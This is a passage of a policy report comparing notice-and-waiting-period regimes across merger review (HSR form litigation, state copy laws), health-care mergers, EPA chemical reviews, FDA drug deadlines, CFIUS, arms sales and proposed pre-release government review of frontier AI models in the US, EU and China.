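The FTC appealed, arguing among other things that the judge should not have required proof that the form would have stopped an actual merger. According to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, kept the new form in force for a month while it considered whether to pause the ruling for longer. On 19 March it refused to do so. Katten (2026) notes that companies could then return to the old form immediately, although the FTC still accepts the new one from anyone who prefers it. Staff can still ask companies to provide the same information voluntarily, or seek it through a second request.

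When the agencies asked the public about hiring deals on 25 March, they also asked how to improve the form. In May the Fifth Circuit paused the appeal until 31 December 2026. The court requires a progress report every 60 days, according to National Law Review's *HSR Form Dispute* (2026). No replacement had been proposed by November, and National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* still advised companies that month to use the old form.

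The agencies received 55 comments. The Chamber objected that the agencies were treating the rejected 2025 form as their starting point. Mondaq's *Antitrust HSR Update* (2026) explains that starting from that form lets the agencies present a new rule as a reduction in paperwork, while starting from the old form would require them to justify every addition.

Dechert, a law firm that prepares these filings, wanted to keep the written description of competing products and the naming of one manager as the deal's leader. It wanted to cut lists of directors repeated for every subsidiary, a breakdown of the ten largest customers, and questions about suppliers that a company would not normally investigate. Dechert's clients would have to do the work, so the description it was willing to keep is probably not very burdensome. The description is also the part most likely to reveal a competitor like Elm.

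Other comments reflected the interests of the groups that sent them. Mondaq's *Too Much Or Not Enough?* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association said the old form worked perfectly well for hospitals, while the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, wanted merging companies to report more about their effect on health workers.

The FTC now has over a year of filings on the longer form, which it didn't have in 2024. It could count how often staff had to ask for more information, or how often companies withdrew and refiled, and compare those counts with earlier years. It could also look for deals that staff investigated because of something in the new sections. A handful of such deals would answer the judge's main criticism better than another appeal to the agency's experience.

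### Who may read a filing

The FTC and the Justice Department may give an HSR filing to Congress, but they may not make it public except as part of a legal proceeding, and the public cannot obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. The agencies will not confirm that a filing exists unless they grant early termination.

This secrecy makes a broad notice requirement easier to accept. Companies hand over internal studies of their competitors and prices, often before they announce the deal. If rivals could read the file, a bidder would face the same problem as under the Illinois law in *Edgar v. MITE*.

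But secrecy also keeps out people who could help. National Law Review points out that customers and competitors may know that a small company is becoming a serious threat, or that buyers have few alternatives. They can't volunteer this if they haven't heard about the deal. Staff can call them, but working out whom to call is harder when the file contains little information.

State attorneys general had a similar problem. They can sue to stop a merger under federal antitrust law, but in 1985 two federal appeals courts held that the FTC could not give them HSR filings. The states therefore needed the companies' permission, known as a waiver. Companies often have a reason to grant one if a state is already investigating, since they want all the reviews to finish together, but they have much less reason if the state has not noticed the deal.

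During the FTC's rulemaking, a group of state attorneys general asked it to publish the existence of each filing and the end date of its waiting period, arguing that the Act did not require the agency to keep either secret. The FTC declined, but it added two optional boxes to the new form so that companies could let chosen states know about a filing without letting them read it. The old form, now back in use, doesn't have these boxes.

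### Copies for the states

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states, found a way around the federal restriction in 2024. Under its Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Act, the companies themselves send the state a copy of their federal filing. Washington and Colorado adopted the act in 2025. California's governor signed a version on 10 February 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

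A company must send its form if its principal place of business is in the state, or if its annual sales there of the goods or services involved in the deal are at least 20% of the federal filing threshold. In 2026, that 20% is $26.78 million. A company based in the state sends all the attachments with the form, while one that meets only the sales test sends them if the attorney general asks. Washington also requires the form from health care providers that do business in the state.

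Suppose Birch has its headquarters in Denver, and Alder, based in another state, sells $200 million of dialysis machines a year in California. Birch has to send Colorado its whole filing. From January, Alder has to send California its form. Birch sells only $10 million of machines in California, so it sends nothing there, and the state receives only Alder's form.

HSF Kramer (2026) compares the model act with California's version. Washington and Colorado follow the model act on the points below.

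| | Washington and Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the copy | Same time as the federal filing | Within one business day |
| Filing fee | None | $1,000 for companies based there, $500 for others |
| Maximum penalty for each day without filing | $10,000 | $25,000, after three business days to correct the failure |
| Warning to the company before sharing with another state | Two business days | Five business days |

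The states must keep the filings confidential, but they may share them with other states that have adopted the act or an equivalent. California also requires the other state to promise confidentiality. Each new adoption therefore makes the act more useful to the states that already have it. In the example, Colorado could share Birch's filing with California.

Mayer Brown (2026) listed no other adoptions as of 2 March. Indiana was the furthest along, with a bill that had passed one chamber of its legislature. More states may follow. According to National Law Review, Democrats won 22 of the 34 attorney general races it counted after the November elections, and some of the winners may seek their own notice laws.

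The copies contain only what the federal form requires. Washington and Colorado therefore lost the longer descriptions too when the Fifth Circuit let the Texas ruling take effect in March, although neither state was a party to the case. A state could ask for more under its own law, but companies would then have to prepare a second notice instead of copying the first.

### Notice without a wait

None of the three acts creates a waiting period. A state can use the federal waiting period but doesn't control when it ends. Suppose Alder files on Monday 5 April 2027. California gets the form by 6 April and asks for the attachments the next day. Alder has seven business days to send them, so they may not arrive until Friday 16 April. The federal waiting period ends on 5 May, which would leave California 19 days to read the attachments and ask a court to stop the deal. If the FTC and the Justice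 Department grant early termination on 16 April, California would have no time left.

A second request would give the state months, but only when a federal agency is already investigating and the state's help matters less. The state most needs time of its own when the federal agencies see no problem, perhaps because the harm is local, and those deals can close after 30 days or sooner.

The Washington and Colorado acts are too new, and the filings too secret, for outsiders to judge their results. The best-known case of states helping to stop a merger predates both acts. Kroger announced in October 2022 that it would buy Albertsons, a rival supermarket chain, for $24.6 billion. Washington sued in January 2024 and Colorado in February. The FTC sued later that month, joined by eight other states and the District of Columbia. On 10 December 2024, a federal judge in Oregon and a state judge in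 Seattle ruled against the merger, and Albertsons ended the agreement the next day.

Washington and Colorado had well over a year to prepare, but that time did not come from a state notice law. They learned about the deal from a public announcement, and it did not close during that time because the federal review was unfinished and the companies had agreed to wait. The case shows that states can use time well when they have it, but an earlier copy of the form would have made little difference because everyone already knew about the deal. It would also have made little difference to Paramount Skydance's planned $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, over which states sued and, according to Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*, later settled. The new acts should help most with unannounced deals worth a few hundred million dollars, for which a state may have only the 30 days.

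### Health care laws with their own wait

Some states do make companies wait in health care. Massachusetts and Oregon show two ways of doing this.

| | Massachusetts | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before closing | 60 days | 180 days |
| First look | 30 days | 30 days |
| Full review | Up to 185 days from notice, longer if information is late, then 30 more days before closing | Up to 180 days from notice, longer if the companies agree |
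| The reviewer's power | Publish a report and refer the deal to the attorney general | Approve the deal, attach conditions or refuse it |

Massachusetts has a notice-and-wait rule, while Oregon requires approval. Both states publish information about the deals, so patients, doctors and employers can comment during the review.

The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission cannot block a merger, but its reports have affected the outcome of some. In 2014 it estimated that the purchase of South Shore Hospital by Partners, the state's largest hospital system, would raise health spending by $23 million to $26 million a year. The attorney general had negotiated a settlement that would have allowed the deal with limits on prices. In January 2015 a judge who had the Commission's findings before her rejected the settlement, and Partners dropped the purchase the following month. In 2018 the Commission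 warned that the merger of Beth Israel Deaconess and Lahey Health could add more than $128 million a year to spending. The attorney general let that merger proceed but capped the new system's price increases for seven years.

In both cases the wait gave the Commission time to publish evidence before the hospitals merged, and others with the power to act then used that evidence. This is more than a state gets from a copy of a federal form. But the reports are forecasts, and the promises the hospitals made in the second merger need to be enforced for years.

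Oregon's greater power makes its results harder to interpret. Oregon Health & Science University and Legacy Health, two large hospital systems in Portland, called off their merger in May 2025 while the state was reviewing it. They blamed changes in the business environment, so it's unclear how much the review contributed to their decision.

Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Healthcare Quarterly Update Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Illinois and California have widened their notice requirements for health care deals involving private equity firms, which buy companies to resell them.

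A long wait can also harm the business for sale. In March 2024 Oregon used an emergency exemption to let UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, buy the Corvallis Clinic through its subsidiary Optum without a full review. The clinic was running out of money, partly because a cyberattack on another UnitedHealth subsidiary had interrupted payments to it, and it might have closed before a full review was finished.

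## Setting the length of the wait and what happens when it ends

In Massachusetts, a hospital merger can go ahead once the review period ends, but in Oregon the companies need the state's approval. It is hard to isolate the effect of that difference because the two states differ in many other ways. The federal programme that reviews new chemicals allows a cleaner comparison. In 2016 Congress switched it from default clearance to required approval but kept its 90-day review period.

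### New chemicals: the same 90 days under two rules

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976, the same year as the HSR Act, requires a company to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts making or importing a new chemical. The notice must include what the company knows, or can reasonably find out, about the chemical's effects on health and the environment. The company does not have to run new tests unless a separate rule or order requires them. EPA then has five business days to publish the chemical's general type and intended uses, so outsiders hear about a new chemical much sooner than about most mergers.

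Until June 2016, a company could start production after 90 days unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a formal finding on about 20% of notices and "dropped" the other 80% from further review. Staff could drop a chemical after looking at it and deciding it was harmless, but an outsider could not easily tell those chemicals from ones that staff had lacked the data or time to judge.

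Since 2016, EPA has had to make a finding on every notice. If it finds that a chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start at once, even if the 90-day review period hasn't ended. If EPA has too little information to judge, or thinks the chemical may be dangerous, it must issue an order that limits or bans production. It must also act if it finds that the chemical does present an unreasonable risk. If 90 days pass without a finding, EPA must refund the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay. EPA must still make a finding, and the company has to wait until it does.

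### How often EPA meets the deadline

In October 2016, EPA said that it had ruled within 90 days on about 115 notices that were pending when the law changed, and that later notices would get at least an interim finding within the same period (EPA 2016). It did not keep to that schedule for long. The table uses figures from *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

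| Year EPA finished the review | Reviews finished | Within 90 days | 91 to 180 days | More than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 207 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 292 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 237 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 2021 | 85 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| 2022 (to 16 May) | 20 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

These figures exclude notices EPA had not yet decided. In May 2022, it was still reviewing 10% of the premanufacture notices it had received in 2018.

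EPA does not consider these reviews late, because its rules let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day clock, and in almost every long review the company agreed to do so. When EPA checked its records for the six years to July 2022, it found only 22 reviews that had run past 90 days without a suspension, and it attributed those to data-entry errors. So EPA almost always meets the deadline under its own rules, but it rarely finishes a review within 90 days of receiving the notice, which is what matters to a company waiting to open a production line.

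The suspensions are voluntary in the same sense as the timing agreements that merging companies sign. If a company refuses one, EPA must decide with the information it has, and the law requires it to restrict the chemical if that information is inadequate. Even under the old law, when chemicals were cleared if EPA did nothing, some companies suspended the clock because EPA had already found that their chemicals might present an unreasonable risk. Default clearance therefore never guaranteed an answer in 90 days for the chemicals that worried staff most, and mainly sped up decisions on the rest.

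Results also changed under the new rule. EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments* reports that of the roughly 32,000 premanufacture notices it had received by September 2004, about 10% led to restrictions, extra testing or withdrawal by a company facing regulation. Between June 2016 and April 2025, EPA closed 2,267 notices. It allowed 777 chemicals or new uses without restrictions and 1,001 with them. It held back another 23, though a court later threw out nine of those orders, and companies withdrew the remaining 466. EPA therefore restricted at least 44% of the cases it closed, compared with 10% at most under the old law. The need to make a finding probably explains part of this rise, because staff can no longer let a doubtful chemical through by doing nothing. But in 2016 Congress also told EPA to ignore costs when judging risk and to act when it lacked information, and nobody can separate the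 effects of those changes from that of ending default clearance.

EPA still has a backlog. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 571 pending submissions on 1 June 2026, including exemption applications, down from 584 in January. The law firm found that EPA had decided in only 13 cases so far that year that a chemical or microbe was unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, says that 416 of 453 new chemicals under review have passed the 90-day mark and that 307 have waited for more than a year. Some of the delay is on the companies' side. In April 2025, EPA was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order for 136 of 427 pending notices.

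### Why the reviews run late

EPA mostly blames a lack of staff. In fiscal year 2022 the office that reviews chemicals had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees and thought it needed 374. In June 2022 its new chemicals division had two human health assessors, the scientists who judge whether a substance is likely to harm people, and hoped to have about 11. GAO agreed that resources were short but also criticised EPA for having no long-term plan to recruit and keep staff. EPA replied that GAO had put too much weight on planning and not enough on funding.

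EPA also says that the 2016 law increased its workload about fivefold, because it used to make findings on a fifth of notices and now makes them on all notices. That is true for each notice, but companies now send far fewer, and by a rough count the number of findings rose by about half. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* shows 589 premanufacture notices in fiscal year 2015, a fifth of which would be about 118 findings. In 2024 the agency received 167 notices and made 182 findings, a figure that also includes microbes and new uses of existing chemicals. The sharpest fall in notices came in fiscal year 2019, and the American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023) links it to a fee increase from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018. Some companies may also have given up on new chemicals because the reviews took so long.

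Companies also delay reviews by sending information late. EPA then has to redo its risk assessment, sometimes more than once, which can add months. An environmental group told the auditors that companies could fix much of this by sending complete notices, and that speed was the wrong measure for a law meant to keep dangerous chemicals off the market. Industry groups answered that new chemicals are usually safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review leaves people exposed to the older substance. Both arguments are reasonable, and how much weight each deserves depends on the chemical.

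Required approval can be faster than this when an agency has few notices and can judge them quickly. The same law gives EPA the same 90 days to review genetically modified microbes, and from 2017 to May 2022 EPA met that deadline in 65 to 97% of cases each year. It had only 13 to 40 of these reviews a year, and they were probably easier cases, since it cleared all but one of the microbes without restrictions.

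Congress considered changes in 2026. Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize TSCA* (2026) describes a draft bill that would limit voluntary suspensions and make the head of EPA personally issue a statement about every late review. A Senate draft would sort notices into four tiers, so that familiar types of chemical get less scrutiny than novel ones. According to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Summary of “The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act”*, companies could also get a faster review by paying accredited outside assessors to check a chemical before EPA sees it. That would relieve the staff shortage, but the assessors would depend on the companies for business.

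Neither summary mentions a return to clearance by silence. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a law firm's comparison, noted in March that nobody had formally introduced either draft. Congress then postponed the reforms and extended EPA's power to charge fees until 11 December, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

### Drugs: silence allows a trial but not a sale

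Drug law uses both rules for the same product at different stages. Before a company first tries a new drug in people, it sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) results from animal studies, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The company can begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives this application unless the agency orders a "clinical hold", which stops the trial until the company has dealt with the FDA's concerns. An ethics board must separately approve the trial.

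Default clearance is less risky here than it would be for a sale. The first trials usually involve a few dozen closely watched volunteers. If FDA staff miss something in the 30 days, the agency can still order a hold at any time afterwards, although that may come too late for the first volunteers.

A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, however long that takes. Before 1962, under a 1938 law, it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was weak. To keep the drug off the market, she had to find a new objection each time the 60 days were about to run out. She would tell the company that its application was incomplete, which meant it had to resubmit and start another 60 days.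 By the end of 1961, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Later that year, Congress replaced default clearance with a requirement that the FDA approve a new drug before it could be sold.

Requiring approval created the opposite problem of slow reviews, and patients and companies were complaining about them by the 1980s. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA commits to target dates. After an initial 60-day check, it now aims to decide 90% of standard applications for drugs with new active ingredients within ten months, and 90% of priority applications within six. If the FDA misses a target, the drug is not automatically approved. The FDA can also meet the target by sending a letter that explains why it cannot approve the drug yet.

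### Do deadlines make reviewers careless?

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after the 1992 law, FDA approvals bunched in the weeks just before the target dates. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a target had 5.5 times the odds of a company later withdrawing them for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

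Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied in a letter to the journal that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own data showed no statistically significant link with safety problems. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

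The bunching is good evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides, because it appeared only after the deadlines did. The link with safety is harder to interpret, because reviewers take longer over difficult drugs. More of those drugs will still be undecided as the deadline approaches, and they might have caused more problems whenever the FDA approved them. Drugs approved shortly after the deadline provide a check. They took even longer to review, so they should be at least as difficult. If they turn out safer, the rush before the deadline is a more likely explanation than the difficulty of the drugs.

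Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided some of this difficulty by studying dates with no legal importance. They found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times later had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. They think that officials hurry to finish pending work. An approaching holiday doesn't make a drug harder to judge, so this design is less open to the objection that difficult drugs cluster before the date. It is not a randomised experiment, though. Companies have some control over when they apply, and the number of side effects that doctors report depends partly on how many people take the drug.

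The two designs suggest that an agency should be able to say "not yet" on the last day. The FDA can do this with a letter. Under default clearance, an agency can do it only by taking formal action against the company, which is harder to do in a hurry. Neither design can show whether deadlines are worth having, because neither measures how much patients benefit when a good drug arrives sooner. They also don't show that a longer period would help, since reviewers might bunch their decisions before the later date.

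### Foreign investment: a clock in stages

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, checks whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. After it accepts a full notice, it has 45 days for a review. If it still has concerns, it can take another 45 days for an investigation, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. It can clear the deal, agree on conditions with the companies or send the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Only the president can prohibit the deal. The process can take up to 120 days.

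Most companies don't have to notify CFIUS but may do so because clearance generally protects them from a later order to undo the deal. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon without first notifying the committee. President Obama ordered it to sell them six months later. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have let Ralls see and answer the unclassified evidence, but courts cannot review the president's judgment about the security risk.

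Companies can also file a short declaration, which CFIUS must assess within 30 days. CFIUS may reply that it cannot reach a conclusion on the declaration alone, which neither clears nor blocks the deal. The companies can then decide whether to close the deal and risk a later review.

Staged time limits reserve the longest reviews for the deals that need them, and the process ends with a decision by a named person whom voters can hold responsible. But companies can extend the review beyond the outer limit by withdrawing their notice and refiling it, which the HSR Act also allows. Nippon Steel announced its purchase of U.S. Steel in December 2023. The companies refiled their notice in September 2024, and in December the committee told President Biden that its members could not agree. He blocked the deal on 3 January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the purchase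 in June, with conditions that gave the government a say in some of the company's decisions. That final decision came a year and a half after the announcement, although the process has a nominal limit of 120 days.

### Arms sales: thirty days without a workable veto

The president must formally notify Congress before the United States makes a large arms sale to another government. Congress then generally has 30 days to object, or 15 if the buyer is in NATO or is one of a few other close allies. Congress has the time and expert staff to review the sale, but no practical way to stop it.

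Congress originally gave itself the power to block a sale by a vote of both chambers, which the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress could not use this kind of vote to overrule the executive. Since then Congress has had to pass a resolution that the president, who proposed the sale, can veto, so opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

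Congress came very close to blocking a sale in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency, which let it skip the waiting period for 22 sales worth about $8 billion to Saudi Arabia and other countries. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him.

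The Stinger missiles show that a wait can still change a decision by giving opponents time to make it politically damaging. But members of Congress have more influence before the formal notice. By custom, the State Department first shows a planned sale to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees and usually holds it back while one of them objects. No law requires this, and administrations have sometimes gone ahead despite an objection. Extending the 30-day wait would help Congress little unless blocking a sale also became easier.

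### Twenty-four notices and four reviewers

Whether an agency can finish its reviews in time largely determines how much the choice between default clearance and approval matters. Suppose an agency receives 24 notices a year about a risky new product. Each takes 40 staff-days to review, and the waiting period is 30 days, or about 20 working days. The reviews take 960 staff-days a year, exactly the capacity of four reviewers who each work 240 days.

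If two notices arrive on the first of each month, the four reviewers finish both within the month, so it makes no difference to the companies whether silence would have counted as approval or refusal.

Now suppose that six notices arrive on 1 January and the other 18 arrive at even intervals from February to December. Reviewing the six takes 240 staff-days, and the team has 80 in January. All four reviewers work together on one notice at a time, in order of arrival, so they finish two in January.

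Under default clearance, the companies behind the other four notices can launch their products at the end of January without a review. The reviewers start February with no backlog and finish the remaining 18 notices on time. Under approval, the four companies wait, and the last gets its answer at the end of March. By then new notices have arrived, and the team has so little spare time that it does not get back to answering new notices within 30 days until mid-October.

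| Result over the year | Default clearance | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Notices reviewed | 20 | 24 |
| Products launched without a review | 4 | 0 |
| Notices that take more than 30 days | 0 | 18 |
| Longest wait | 30 days | About three months |

If companies must wait for approval, one busy month makes 18 of them late, most of which filed long after January. Together they wait about 16 months beyond the 30-day period, which totals $16 million if a month's delay costs a company $1 million. Requiring approval is then the better rule if the average unreviewed launch would do more than $4 million of harm that a review would have prevented. A product that could kill people could easily do that much harm, but the expected harm from most mergers between companies that don't compete is probably much lower.

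To handle the busiest month, the agency would need 12 reviewers, who would have work for only a third of the year. EPA's new chemical notices bunch like this. In the six months to March 2025, it received an average of 14 a month, but the monthly number ranged from 5 to 33. Default clearance also gives a company with a worrying product a reason to file when the agency is busiest. If the product needed approval, the company would gain nothing by joining a long queue.

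The same four people would do better to spend five staff-days on a first look at each of the six January notices, which would take 30 of their 80 staff-days. If two of the products look dangerous, finishing those reviews takes another 70 staff-days, and the team has only 50 left in January. If it could extend the wait for those two, as a second request does in merger law, it would finish them about a week into February. The other four products would launch on time after only the first look, so this approach works only if staff can spot the dangerous products in five staff-days each.

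## Notice and review rules for releasing AI models

No federal law in the United States makes an AI developer wait before releasing a model. Since June 2026 the government has asked developers for up to 30 days' access to some models before release, but they can refuse. Several bills in Congress would make this access mandatory. California requires a public report no later than the day of release. The European Union requires notice much earlier but doesn't delay the launch. China generally makes developers register a public chatbot before launching it.

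### A month's access by consent

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to show the government a "covered frontier model" before they share it with other outside partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides how strong a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count, and the agencies measure those abilities with classified tests.

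Alder can compare the price of a merger with a published threshold, but an AI developer has to ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies, because the tests are classified. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so the order doesn't apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking.

A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The 30 days therefore run up to the planned release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, three days' access would also meet the order's terms.

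The order doesn't list any documents that a developer must hand over. It provides for trade secret protection and limits on how officials use what they see. It has no penalty, and it needs no rule about what happens when the 30 days end, because the developer is free to release the model at any time. One clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. That limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still require any of the three by statute.

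The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework could miss dangerous models if big developers decline to take part, if the NSA draws the category too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal computer systems gives hackers a target. Merger files, which include companies' internal studies of their markets, carry a similar risk, but a thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself.

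### State laws: a report by launch day

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 58 days to reach that threshold. Developers can calculate the total themselves, so they can tell whether the law applies without asking anyone.

The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a material risk that the model will contribute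 to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These large developers must also publish and follow a general safety framework.

The state does not review the report first, and the developer can publish it on the morning of the launch. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The Williams Act similarly lets a bidder keep its offer secret until the day it opens, but shareholders then have at least two weeks, and usually four, to read the disclosure before the offer closes. A customer can read an AI developer's report before buying access to the model, but someone who might be harmed by another person's use of the model gets no waiting period.

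New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set no waiting period and left developers to judge the risk themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

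Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, the third state frontier safety law, in the weeks before a federal proposal in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That proposal and its successor would override much of the three states' legislation.

### Europe: early notice, and a report at launch

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that line or learning that it will. This usually happens while the model is still in training. The notice must show that the model meets the test, and the developer can also argue that the model is an exception. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk on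 its own initiative.

The notice brings the model under a second set of duties, which include testing it for dangerous abilities, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents, but it does not start a waiting period. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil these duties. Most of the leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter, although Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

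Under the code, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report describes the model, explains why the developer decided to release it, and documents the risks, the safeguards and any work by outside evaluators. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter interim report.

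The Commission therefore learns early that a powerful model exists, but it may not see the main evidence about its dangers until the launch or three weeks after it. This order would seem odd in merger review, but it makes more sense if the Commission expects to act on models that are already on sale, which the Act allows. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers help little once a developer has published the model's weights.

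### China: register first

China's rules come closest to an approval regime. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and a filing from anyone who offers the public a generative AI service "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The developer submits the documents to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch and receives a filing number, which it must display to users.

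The filing requirement depends on influence over the public, so a small chatbot can need a filing while a far more capable model that a company uses only internally does not. The tests therefore focus on the model's answers. In guidance issued in 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee told developers to ask the model at least 1,000 test questions and have people check that at least 90% of the answers were acceptable. Developers use two other sets of questions to check that the model refuses what it should and doesn't refuse harmless questions too often. Unacceptable content includes discrimination, breaches of privacy and anything that undermines "socialist core values".

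The rules on algorithm filings give officials 30 working days once the papers are complete. The rules don't provide for automatic approval if officials fail to respond, and officials can ask for more material, so a filing can take months. Officials can order corrections to a service that breaks the rules, or suspend it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, 238 of them that year. These figures show that a government can register hundreds of AI services before launch, but they provide little evidence of how well officials would spot a model that could help with a cyberattack, because the tests mainly measure other things.

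### Bills that would send models to a federal agency first

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer had announced it on 18 September, and some coverage then, such as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, described it as already introduced. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the Commerce Department would work with the NSA and others to write regulations for "covered foundation models".

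Before releasing such a model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the review would be broader than the one under Trump's order. It would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government did not finish its review in time, the developer could go ahead.

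Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about the clearances, since some knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks is secret. His point about capacity is less certain, because a law can give an agency a deadline without giving it enough staff to meet it, as EPA's chemical reviewers found.

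Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require less. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. The bill covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, would decide how to test for this. Utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure could try models in a secure NSA facility before release, so more people would see a model early than are allowed to read a merger filing.

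Warner's bill would not let the NSA stop a release. The agency would only offer "voluntary security guidance", and the developer could launch on day 21 whatever the guidance contained. As with Congress's review of arms sales, the rule requires notice and a wait but gives the reviewer no power to act. A developer that fails to give the NSA access would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the agency's guidance. It would first have seven days to avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access.

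The penalty clause is flawed because a slow response from the NSA would increase a developer's fine. If a developer gives access ten days late and does not withdraw the model, the daily fine continues until the developer receives the NSA's guidance, but the bill sets no deadline for that guidance. The bill also directs the NSA to use computing resources provided under an executive order that Trump rescinded in January 2025, which suggests that parts of the bill were written before 2026. PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* gives the bill's number as S. 5061 and lists no cosponsors.

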